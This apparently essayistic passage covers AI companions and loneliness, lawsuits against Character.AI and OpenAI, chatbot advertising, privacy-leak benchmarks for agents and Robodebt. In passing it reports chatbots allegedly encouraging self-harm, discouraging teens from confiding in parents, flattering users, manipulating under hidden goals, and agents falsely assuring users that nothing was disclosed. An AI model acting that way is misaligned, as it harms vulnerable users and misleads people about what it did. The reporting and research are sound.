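In interviews for *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), some users described turning to their AI companions more and more for reassurance and help with personal difficulties. One was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". The remark doesn't establish whether the companion had displaced other people or the user was already isolated.

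Randomised trials can separate these possibilities because researchers decide at random who uses a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), by Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on farewell messages, summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, although people assigned a companion may not become as attached as those who seek one out.

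A larger trial did find an effect on loneliness, but it studied a different kind of AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who gave them up for 14 days became less lonely than the others, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. The statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.03 at the end of the break and 0.02 at the later check), and participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

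In this trial, 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. They didn't have AI companions, and no chatbot was pleading with them to stay. During the break, some of them asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT. An assistant can apparently make people a little lonelier just by being useful, so a rise in loneliness doesn't by itself show that an operator has exploited anyone.

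The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed people who had chosen to use companions themselves. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people seemed to explain part of this. But only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and got similar results when they left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. Such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who dropped out, who may have been unusually happy or unhappy.

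On this evidence, an AI companion can probably make a bad evening better. No trial has lasted long enough to show whether years of use make people lonelier. A company that sells companions to lonely people can't fairly claim the question is settled in its favour, and it has the records that would help answer it.

### Young people and what surveys can't show

Common Sense Media estimated in 2025 that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month (*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, 2025). A Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). In a survey of 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of young people had an AI companion, and most of those said they could open up to it more easily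 than to certain friends or family members (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

The figures depend on what counts as a companion, since someone who once asked ChatGPT for comfort and someone who talks to the same character every night may both say they have one. Young people's opinions of their AI companions also differ by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship highly, but only 12% of the Poles did.

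In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers warn that loneliness may lead people to AI, that AI may affect their social lives, or that something else may explain both. The first explanation alone could produce a large difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 out of 100 young people are lonely, that half of them and a quarter of the others use a companion, and that companions have no effect on anyone. About 46% of users would then be lonely, compared with about 22% of non-users.

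| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 15 | 17.5 | 46% |
| Don't use one | 15 | 52.5 | 22% |

Companion users would be twice as likely to be lonely, although the companions had no effect on them. The survey could show the same result even if companions helped a little, as long as enough lonely people sought them out.

Whether AI companions cause loneliness or lonely people seek them out matters less for exploitation than for harm, though. If loneliness leads young people to companions, companies are selling to an unusually vulnerable group, and Goodin's duty applies whether or not the product makes the loneliness worse. Young users are also poorly placed to judge what they are giving away. A 15-year-old may understand that the character isn't real but not know how the company makes money from the conversation.

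### Allegations against Character.AI and OpenAI

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and released previously secret parts of the complaint in October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the state's allegations that in 2025 some of the service's chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves, and that one insulted a user who was worried about their weight. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user reported a chatbot's hostile replies to the company's help centre. It says that some of the users were children but doesn't give the ages of the people in its examples, and the circumstances of the conversations are unclear.

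Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi tried and failed to get the chatbots to behave as the complaint describes. A mother had already sued the company in 2024, blaming it for her son's suicide.

If the quoted replies are real, they are closer to abuse than to exploitation, because a company seems unlikely to gain when its chatbot insults a customer. A charge of exploitation would need more, for example that the company knew its characters were harming children and left them running because children used them so much.

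Allegations of that kind are central to a more recent group of lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, using the same outside lawyers and complaints that shared long passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main claim is deception: the states allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. Other claims concern children's data. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

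Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). If true, this matters a great deal on Goodin's account, because someone who confides only in the chatbot comes to depend on it alone.

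OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and consults outside experts. In August 2026 it introduced a version for teenagers meant to reduce their exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Common Sense Media says that some of the protections in the teenage version don't work as intended. Its research director for young people and AI, Laura Zimmerman, doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

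The average would be a poor measure of dependence even if OpenAI knew every user's age. If 98% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 2% spent four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. These figures are invented but consistent with OpenAI's statement, and the states are worried about users like those 2%.

The states will find it easier to show that sycophancy increases use than that OpenAI intended it to build dependence. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to a flattering model. But OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model within days, which it would have had less reason to do if it wanted users to become dependent. Ferguson's account would not require proof of intent, since it is enough that the company ought to have known. Under consumer protection law, the states could win by proving that OpenAI made false claims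 about safety, without proving that it exploited anybody. The cases are at an early stage, and the claims against OpenAI remain allegations.

### Advertising as a conflict of interest

A doctor who receives money from a drug company has a conflict of interest, even if every prescription she writes is correct. Her patients rely on her to judge what is good for them, and the money gives her a reason to judge differently. Users are in a similar position when a chatbot gives them advice while its operator earns money from advertisers. The conflicting interest is the operator's rather than the chatbot's, but the operator controls the chatbot's instructions and training.

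The for-profit colleges had to infer from clicks and searches who was poor or traumatised, whereas people tell chatbots such things directly and often in detail. Companion chatbots are an especially bad place for advertisements, because a user who thinks of the conversation as a friendship is unlikely to treat a product recommendation as a sales pitch.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some adults in the United States. It said that they would be labelled, separate from the answers and unable to influence them. It also said that it would not show them to users it believed to be under 18, or near conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health. These rules address the most obvious danger, that the chatbot presents a sponsored product as its own choice, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. An operator that sells advertisements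 earns more when people talk for longer, so it has a reason to make the model more engaging even if advertisers never influence the answers.

How much this matters depends partly on whether a model favors its operator or the user when their interests conflict. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested in 2025 usually cheated when told to. In 2026, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics far more often when given a hidden goal than when told to help people decide. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost entirely stopped recommending an upgrade to a confused elderly customer once the price became very high.

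None of these tests involved real advertisements, so they are indirect evidence. They suggest that a model usually follows its instructions but may side with the user when the harm is large and obvious. Most sponsored advice would do smaller, less obvious harm, such as steering people towards a mattress that costs $80 more than an equally good one. A million such sales would bring someone an extra $80 million.

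### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it exempts those that companies use only for customer service. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services.

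When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the law also requires it to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it requires operators to remind adults as well as minors that the companion isn't human.

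The rules on suicide and self-harm directly address the kind of conduct that Kentucky alleges. The reminders are less useful against exploitation, because the widower already knows that his companion is a program, just as the hiker knew that she was buying water. The duties towards minors that California imposes on operators also depend on the operator knowing a user's age, and Zimmerman doubts that OpenAI does.

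An early draft of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or otherwise encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement, so a company can now send every reminder on time and still train its companion to keep people talking. Neither law addresses the widower's dependence on a single company. A right to take his companion's memories to a competitor would help, because he could then leave when the price went up.

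## Privacy as a test of moral judgment

The operator of the widower's companion app has a year of his conversations about his wife by the time he thinks of leaving. He was glad to tell the companion about her last illness, but he would not want the details to appear in an advertisement for funeral insurance or in a message that an AI assistant wrote to his landlord.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

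Helen Nissenbaum, who also helped develop the account of manipulation as hidden influence, built a theory of privacy around cases like this. Under her theory, contextual integrity, privacy is kept when information flows by the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, for money or because the law requires it).

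Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives the example of a doctor who could share a patient's records with another doctor, which few patients would mind, or sell them to a marketing company, which most would. The sender, the subject and the records are the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms differ.

The theory does not equate privacy with secrecy. A patient whose doctors and family know about her illness can still have a claim that her employer shouldn't hear of it. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, follow Nissenbaum in pointing out that when people call something secret, they usually mean it is secret from particular people.

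It also differs from the view that privacy is control over one's data. An employer can properly report wages to the tax office without the employee's permission, and sharing data can seem improper even with permission if the person only ticked a box under long terms of service.

Contextual integrity works best where the norms are old and well known, as in medicine. It gives less guidance about chatbots, because people haven't settled whether talking to one is more like confiding in a friend, consulting a doctor or typing into a search engine.

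### Booking a table

Suppose a woman having chemotherapy asks an assistant with access to her email to book a restaurant for herself and five colleagues. Her inbox contains a letter in which the hospital names her cancer and tells her to avoid raw and unpasteurised food. The restaurant needs to know which foods she must avoid, but not that she has cancer. Changing the details of the case one at a time shows how much they affect what the assistant should disclose.

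| What changes | The flow | Is it proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The assistant tells the restaurant her diagnosis in order to book a table | No |
| Type of information | It says that one guest can't eat raw or unpasteurised food | Yes |
| Recipient | It tells a paramedic her diagnosis after she collapses at the table | Yes |
| Sender | She tells the waiter about her diagnosis herself | Yes, if she wants to |
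| Subject | The diagnosis is a colleague's, who told her in confidence | No, and she can't authorise it |
| Terms | She has asked the assistant to explain her illness to the restaurant | Yes |

A list of secret facts wouldn't spare the assistant these decisions, because whether to share a fact depends on who would receive it. A rule against revealing any diagnosis would also stop the assistant from telling the paramedic. The same is true of ordinary facts. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which a courier needs and a product-support desk usually doesn't.

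"Share only what the task requires" is a much better rule, and it works in the restaurant case. But someone still has to work out what each task requires and who will see the message. If the restaurant copies its booking notes to all six guests, her colleagues will see even the remark about raw food, and one of them may guess the reason for it.

Privacy is a good test of moral competence because a model has to share a fact in one case and withhold the same fact in another, so it can't pass by memorising which facts sound sensitive. People also agree about many of the cases. When Mireshghallah and colleagues asked groups of five people whether someone should reveal another person's secret, the majority favoured keeping the secret in 261 of 270 scenarios.

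### What the tests have found

The ConfAIde benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. In its hardest part, models summarised a meeting for everyone who attended. Before one person joined, some colleagues had discussed a secret about them, such as a health problem or a surprise party. GPT-4 included the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although they were instructed to preserve privacy.

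Another part of ConfAIde found a gap between ChatGPT's moral judgments and its conduct. When asked directly whether it was acceptable to pass on a secret, ChatGPT answered wrongly in only 4% of scenarios. But when it had to write what the person keeping the secret should say, it revealed the secret in at least one of ten attempts in 93% of scenarios.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) later tested assistants that remember their users. Models wrote messages on behalf of ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts and 46 tasks. The researchers measured the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them, across all the tasks and five attempts at each. The share was 15% for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-5, 44% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. In examples from GPT-5 and Qwen, messages disclosed a suspended nursing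 licence to a landlord and the size of a withheld bonus to an emergency room.

GPT-5 had also decided which facts were proper to share, which may have raised its own score. To limit disputes, the team had it judge each fact from three attitudes to privacy and kept only the facts on which all three agreed. For the average task, this left about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold. The other 56 or so were too doubtful to score, so the results exclude the hardest judgments.

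*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in office work, using 125 simulated tasks. In one, a data scientist wants a bigger computing budget, and the assistant's email to the head of department should include the usage figures but not mention that she plays video games when the machines fail. Nine models leaked sensitive information in 16% to 51% of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% of the necessary information and leaked in 28% of tasks. Its leak rate nearly doubled when users pointed it to particular sources of information without filtering them first.

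Models can differ greatly in how often they leak private information. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that work across a user's messages, calendar, shopping and to-do lists. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%, although both completed most of their tasks. The average was 68%. These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers had searched for scenarios in which other models both completed the task and leaked. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to operate the apps itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message.

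Some of the leaks are also debatable. One user asked Opus to check a to-do list and send Nora "a quick message with the remaining". Opus sent all twelve items, including ones about the vet and the dry cleaner. Goel and Gurevych count this as a serious violation, but a human assistant might have read the request the same way.

*AgentCIScope* (October 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks, running each task five times. The software that connects a model to its tools also affected the results.

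| Model and software | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |

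The last column suggests that most of these leaks aren't random slips. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the same 32.5% chance of leaking on every task in every run, then over five runs it would leak on

$$1 - (1 - 0.325)^5 \approx 86\%$$

of the tasks. It leaked on 46%, so it must have handled many tasks safely every time and misjudged others again and again. That looks more like a blind spot than like carelessness.

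### Whether more reasoning reduces leaks

More reasoning reduces leaks in some experiments and increases them in others. In ConfAIde, telling the models to reason step by step slightly raised the leak rate, from 39% to 40% for GPT-4 and from 57% to 61% for ChatGPT. The researchers read the reasoning behind ChatGPT's leaks and found that in about half of them, ChatGPT acknowledged the importance of privacy and then revealed the secret.

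Results for later models are also mixed. In the tests of long-term memory, a reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B leaked less than the ordinary version and was about as useful. But *Loose Lips* (2026) found that Qwen's reasoning versions leaked more in conversations between agents. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning effort helped GPT-5 only slightly. They also found that larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, perhaps because the smaller ones overlooked sensitive details in long documents and so couldn't repeat them.

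*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that had to decide whether to share a personal detail in situations such as booking a restaurant. Increasing their reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens made the answers about 10 percentage points more private. But the models also withheld details they should have shared more often, and their written reasoning contained private data more often. That data can end up in the answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked for a user's age while booking a table, it refused, then continued reasoning in the answer and mentioned that the user was 41.

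The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing anything. In runs where the models didn't refuse, leaks fell from 52% to 16%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 63% to 86%. By contrast, a separate program that removed private details from finished messages also removed much of what the recipient needed.

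Fu and colleagues found that a similar instruction helped less. It cut GPT-5's violations from 28% to 22%, but GPT-5 then passed on less of the necessary information. Training may work better than instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that training on only about 700 invented examples substantially reduced improper disclosure without making the model less useful.

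These results suggest that models often have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it unless something prompts them to consider the recipient. A model that needs this reminder each time isn't very discreet, but an operator can provide it with very little effort.

### Inferring what nobody disclosed

A model can also work out things that the user never told anyone. Staab, Vero and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that GPT-4 could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. For example, a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at junctions, suggests that the writer drives in Melbourne. Human investigators can make such inferences too, but the models did so far faster and more cheaply, and models have improved greatly since.

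The assistant's job is harder because the recipient may also have a model, which makes it easy to infer private facts from a message. A booking note that asks for no raw food, a seat away from other diners and any week except the one after treatment strongly suggests cancer without mentioning it. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether a curious recipient could work out a user's sensitive traits from indirect cues in an assistant's reply. To avoid blaming the assistant for lucky guesses, it compares each reply with one written for a user who lacks the trait.

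An agent's actions can also reveal private facts about its user. *AgentTell* (2026) studied this in agents that use a web browser. Users' personal attributes and account settings leaked most, and the names of other services where they held accounts leaked least. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. The agent may have failed to recognise the leak, but its assurance would still stop a user from looking for one.

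Inference is hard for contextual integrity to handle because each message, taken alone, may break no norm. The driver in Melbourne was happy for strangers to read about the junction. The objection must be to what someone concludes from many such remarks and how they use that conclusion, as when for-profit colleges looked for people whose searches suggested post-traumatic stress.

### What operators do with conversations

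In all these tests, a model writes or does something that reveals too much. An operator can also expose users by keeping, training on, publishing or selling their conversations, even if the model does nothing wrong. The model doesn't make these decisions and usually has no way of knowing about them.

AI companies now commonly train their models on users' conversations. In 2025, OpenAI's default settings allowed it to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, though not on those of business customers. That August, Anthropic announced that it would also train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, and that it would keep conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days if the user allowed training. These policies protect privacy fairly well if privacy means control, because users can refuse, but less well under contextual integrity if people talk to a chatbot as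 they would to a confidant and never look at the settings.

People do seem to talk to chatbots in this way. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which people disclosed more when they believed their listener was a computer and so couldn't judge them. Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot can lead people to disclose even more.

In the summer of 2025, Fast Company found about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, some about mental health and relationships. The users had created a link to the conversation and ticked a box that made it discoverable, and OpenAI soon removed the option. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, whose share button published them without warning users. Many of these users presumably wanted to show a conversation to one friend, but the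 company made it available to anyone. The exposure came through the companies' sharing features, so better judgment in either model would not have prevented it.

Regulators have mostly acted against this kind of decision. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no working age checks, although the company said it excluded children. The fine came more than two years after the authority ordered Luka, in February 2023, to stop processing Italian users' data.

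The newest cases concern OpenAI. On 13 October 2026, a mother filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California on behalf of her two children, aged 12 and 16. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports her claim that ChatGPT's terms of use are void for minors and that OpenAI therefore never had valid consent to collect children's data. The complaint alleges that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". It also alleges that OpenAI then builds a profile of each child from health information, family details, photographs and voice recordings, and trains its models on the data. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI the next day make similar claims about children's data.

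Adults have sued as well. A suit from May 2026 accuses OpenAI of passing users' data to Google and Meta, according to MLex's *OpenAI hit with federal, California wiretapping claims* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes another suit, which alleges that workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations against OpenAI is true.

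One allegation in the children's case, that OpenAI built ChatGPT to draw personal information out of children, does involve the model's conduct. A model with good judgment might decline to ask a 12-year-old about her family's troubles, or warn her that a company would keep her answer, but it couldn't delete the conversation afterwards.

### Which does more damage

On present evidence, operators' decisions matter more for privacy than models' misjudgments do. Those decisions have exposed hundreds of thousands of real conversations, and a single default setting applies to everyone who never changes it. The evidence that models misjudge what to disclose comes almost entirely from tests with invented people and simulated inboxes, often in scenarios researchers chose for their difficulty. It shows a serious weakness, but not how many users have been harmed. Models' misjudgments could come to matter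 more as more people give agents access to their email, because someone can lose a job or a home if private information reaches even one employer or landlord.

This supports the rival explanation of why artificial agents wrong people. A more discerning assistant would not tell the restaurant the woman's diagnosis, but its operator might still have the hospital's letter. Whether the operator keeps the letter or trains on it depends on its aims and the law.

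The leaks support only part of the central argument. They occur even when the agent has been told to protect privacy, so they don't require a bad operator, and better judgment would clearly prevent many of them. But the argument is also that a system wrongs people because doing so works, and leaking a diagnosis rarely helps an agent book a table. In Goel and Gurevych's experiment, the instruction to name the recipient first reduced leaks and also helped the models complete more tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that most leaks happen on steps where the agent does its job but shares too much.

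Training may explain why. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can weaken its grasp of context, so that it mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application, for example. The operator in such a case wanted a more useful assistant and gained nothing from the disclosure. Poor judgment can therefore harm users even when the harm serves nobody's goal, which the central argument leaves out.

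## Oppression and the violation of rights by automated systems

A company that holds a year of a widower's conversations with his AI companion may never misuse them. But it could publish them, triple his bill or change the companion's personality, and he would have little chance of stopping it. Some philosophers think it is bad to be in somebody's power like this even if they never use it. The problem is worse when a government runs the system, because a person who lives on benefits can't switch to a competitor.

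### Domination and oppression

According to *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices that the other is in a position to make. Pettit starts from the example of a Roman slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because he does as he likes only with the master's permission.

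Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her speak. For Pettit, interference includes removing one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Manipulation can therefore be a form of interference. He thinks people have enough protection, even if it isn't perfect, when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

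Oppression traditionally meant the tyranny of a ruling group. In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), an essay first published in 1988, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young uses the word more broadly, for the injustice that some groups suffer through the everyday practices of a well-intentioned society. Most of the people who sustain this injustice are just doing their jobs. Young thinks no single definition fits every oppressed group, so she describes five forms, which often overlap. The examples in the table illustrate how software could contribute to each.

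| Form | Meaning | How software could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | One group's work benefits another group | A delivery app offers less to drivers who can't afford to refuse a job |
| Marginalisation | Society shuts a group out of useful work | A hiring program rejects everyone with a long gap in employment |
| Powerlessness | People take orders and have little say over their work or lives | Warehouse software sets quotas and cuts hours, and workers can't appeal |
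| Cultural imperialism | A dominant group treats its own ways as normal and other people's as deviant | A filter for abusive language blocks a minority's dialect |
| Violence | People live with the threat of attack or humiliation because of the group they belong to | An image generator undresses women in photographs |

Exploitation has a narrower meaning here than taking unfair advantage of someone, since Young is concerned with transfers from one social group to another.

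Domination and oppression are different from error and bias. A benefits office that sends a man somebody else's bill has made an error, and if its software makes this mistake more often with foreign names, the software is biased. The office doesn't dominate him if he can make it correct the bill and compensate him for the trouble. Even with perfectly accurate and unbiased software, an office dominates its claimants if it can stop anyone's money at will and nobody can make it justify doing so. An auditor who measured only error rates would miss this domination. Bias becomes part of oppression when it adds to disadvantages that the same group already faces in housing, work or the courts.

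### Whether a system without a will can dominate

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that governments could reduce domination by replacing officials' discretion with automated systems. They use "agent" in a stronger sense than "artificial agent" has here, to mean something with a will. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent can dominate.
2. An agent dominates only if it can interfere intentionally.
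3. Automated systems have no wills or intentions.
4. So automated systems can't dominate anyone.
5. So a government that replaces an official's discretion with an automated system removes a source of domination.

Pettit and his followers accept that only agents dominate. Bad weather limits people's choices, but nobody can reasonably resent it. Others think that social structures can dominate too. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) imagines a mugger in a park who could overpower both men and women. In a sexist society, the authorities would punish him only for attacking a man. Gädeke concludes that he dominates only the women, and that the laws and customs that give women a lower standing dominate them even when no mugger is there. On this view, software that assigned people a lower standing might be part of what dominates them.

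The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a case of domination that seems to need no human master. In some warehouses, algorithms assign work, cut the hours of workers who fall behind and can dismiss them. Workers usually can't contest these decisions. Defenders of Pettit's view reply that such systems only help agents to dominate others. That seems right about the warehouse, since the company can change the software whenever it likes and the workers can't.

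The requirement of intention also excludes simple software. Pettit now adds that a dominator must be aware of its power, because someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere isn't really able to interfere. A formula on a server has no such awareness, although the department that installed it knows what the software can do.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) sets a lower bar for having power over someone than for dominating them. A system very probably has such power if it can substantially affect a person, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules fails this test and is only a tool of whoever installed it. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude pass, but it is less clear than he suggests that they are outside their developers' effective control. No employee of OpenAI chooses each of ChatGPT's replies,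 but the company could withdraw a version that flattered users within days when it wanted to.

Sparks and Jayaram allow that a very advanced AI system might have something equivalent to a will, though they considered this a remote possibility when they wrote. It is less remote for agents that make plans and work around restrictions. But even a machine without a will can carry out somebody else's, so the last step of their argument doesn't follow. In their example, a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. If customers can't contest the algorithm's decisions and the bankers answer to nobody, the algorithm just transmits the bankers' will. Sparks and Jayaram therefore claim only that automation reduces domination when an accountable institution adopts the system, people can contest the results, and the system considers only factors that everyone could accept as relevant.

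They add that even rules made by an unaccountable ruler are better than the ruler's whims, because people at least know what to expect. An Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments tested this claim.

### How Robodebt made false debts

Robodebt was the popular name for a system that the Australian government introduced in 2015 to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for their annual earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system divided the annual figure equally among the fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than what a claimant had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the system inferred that they had hidden some of their pay and asked them to prove otherwise. If they couldn't, the government demanded money back.

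Suppose someone has no pay for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their average pay, in Australian dollars, is

$$\frac{13 \times 0 + 13 \times 2{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000.$$

They correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but they now appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every one of those fortnights. To see what they would supposedly owe, take a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A person earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50, so the false debt is

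$$13 \times (500 - 50) = 5{,}850.$$

The method couldn't distinguish this person from a cheat. Each of the three people below earned A$26,000 in the year and claimed benefits for the same 13 fortnights, so their annual tax figures are identical.

| Claimant | Real pay per fortnight on benefits | Reported pay | Debt claimed | Debt owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked only in the other half of the year | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 | A$0 |
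| Worked all year and hid it | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Worked all year and reported it | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$0 |

Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people mostly claim benefits when their earnings are low. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who worked through one long summer would appear to have worked all year.

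The scheme also left people unable to predict how the government would assess them. It covered the years back to 2010–11, so in 2016 the government could ask someone to account for a few weeks' pay from five years earlier. Even a person who had followed every rule in 2011 couldn't have prepared for a method the government adopted in 2015.

According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Some paid because they couldn't find old payslips or assumed the government must be right.

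### What the officials knew

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in LSJ. She described a young man's suicide and families who received debt notices at Christmas.

The Commission also found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the system was operating lawfully. The government continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method broke the law.

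The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. In March 2026 it found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager in the department that developed the scheme, had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for the Cabinet, and Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because a criminal court couldn't use some of the main evidence.

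The government cancelled or refunded the debts based on averaging. It also settled a class action, and claimants received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed that settlement after learning more about what officials had known. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement that requires the government to pay another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The first payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

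Robodebt is a poor example of the dangers of advanced AI. Its software did a simple calculation and didn't choose among actions to pursue a goal, so it barely counts as an artificial agent. Holmes found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal, though the people involved were capable of moral judgment and some used it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the scheme was producing false debts, but they kept it running.

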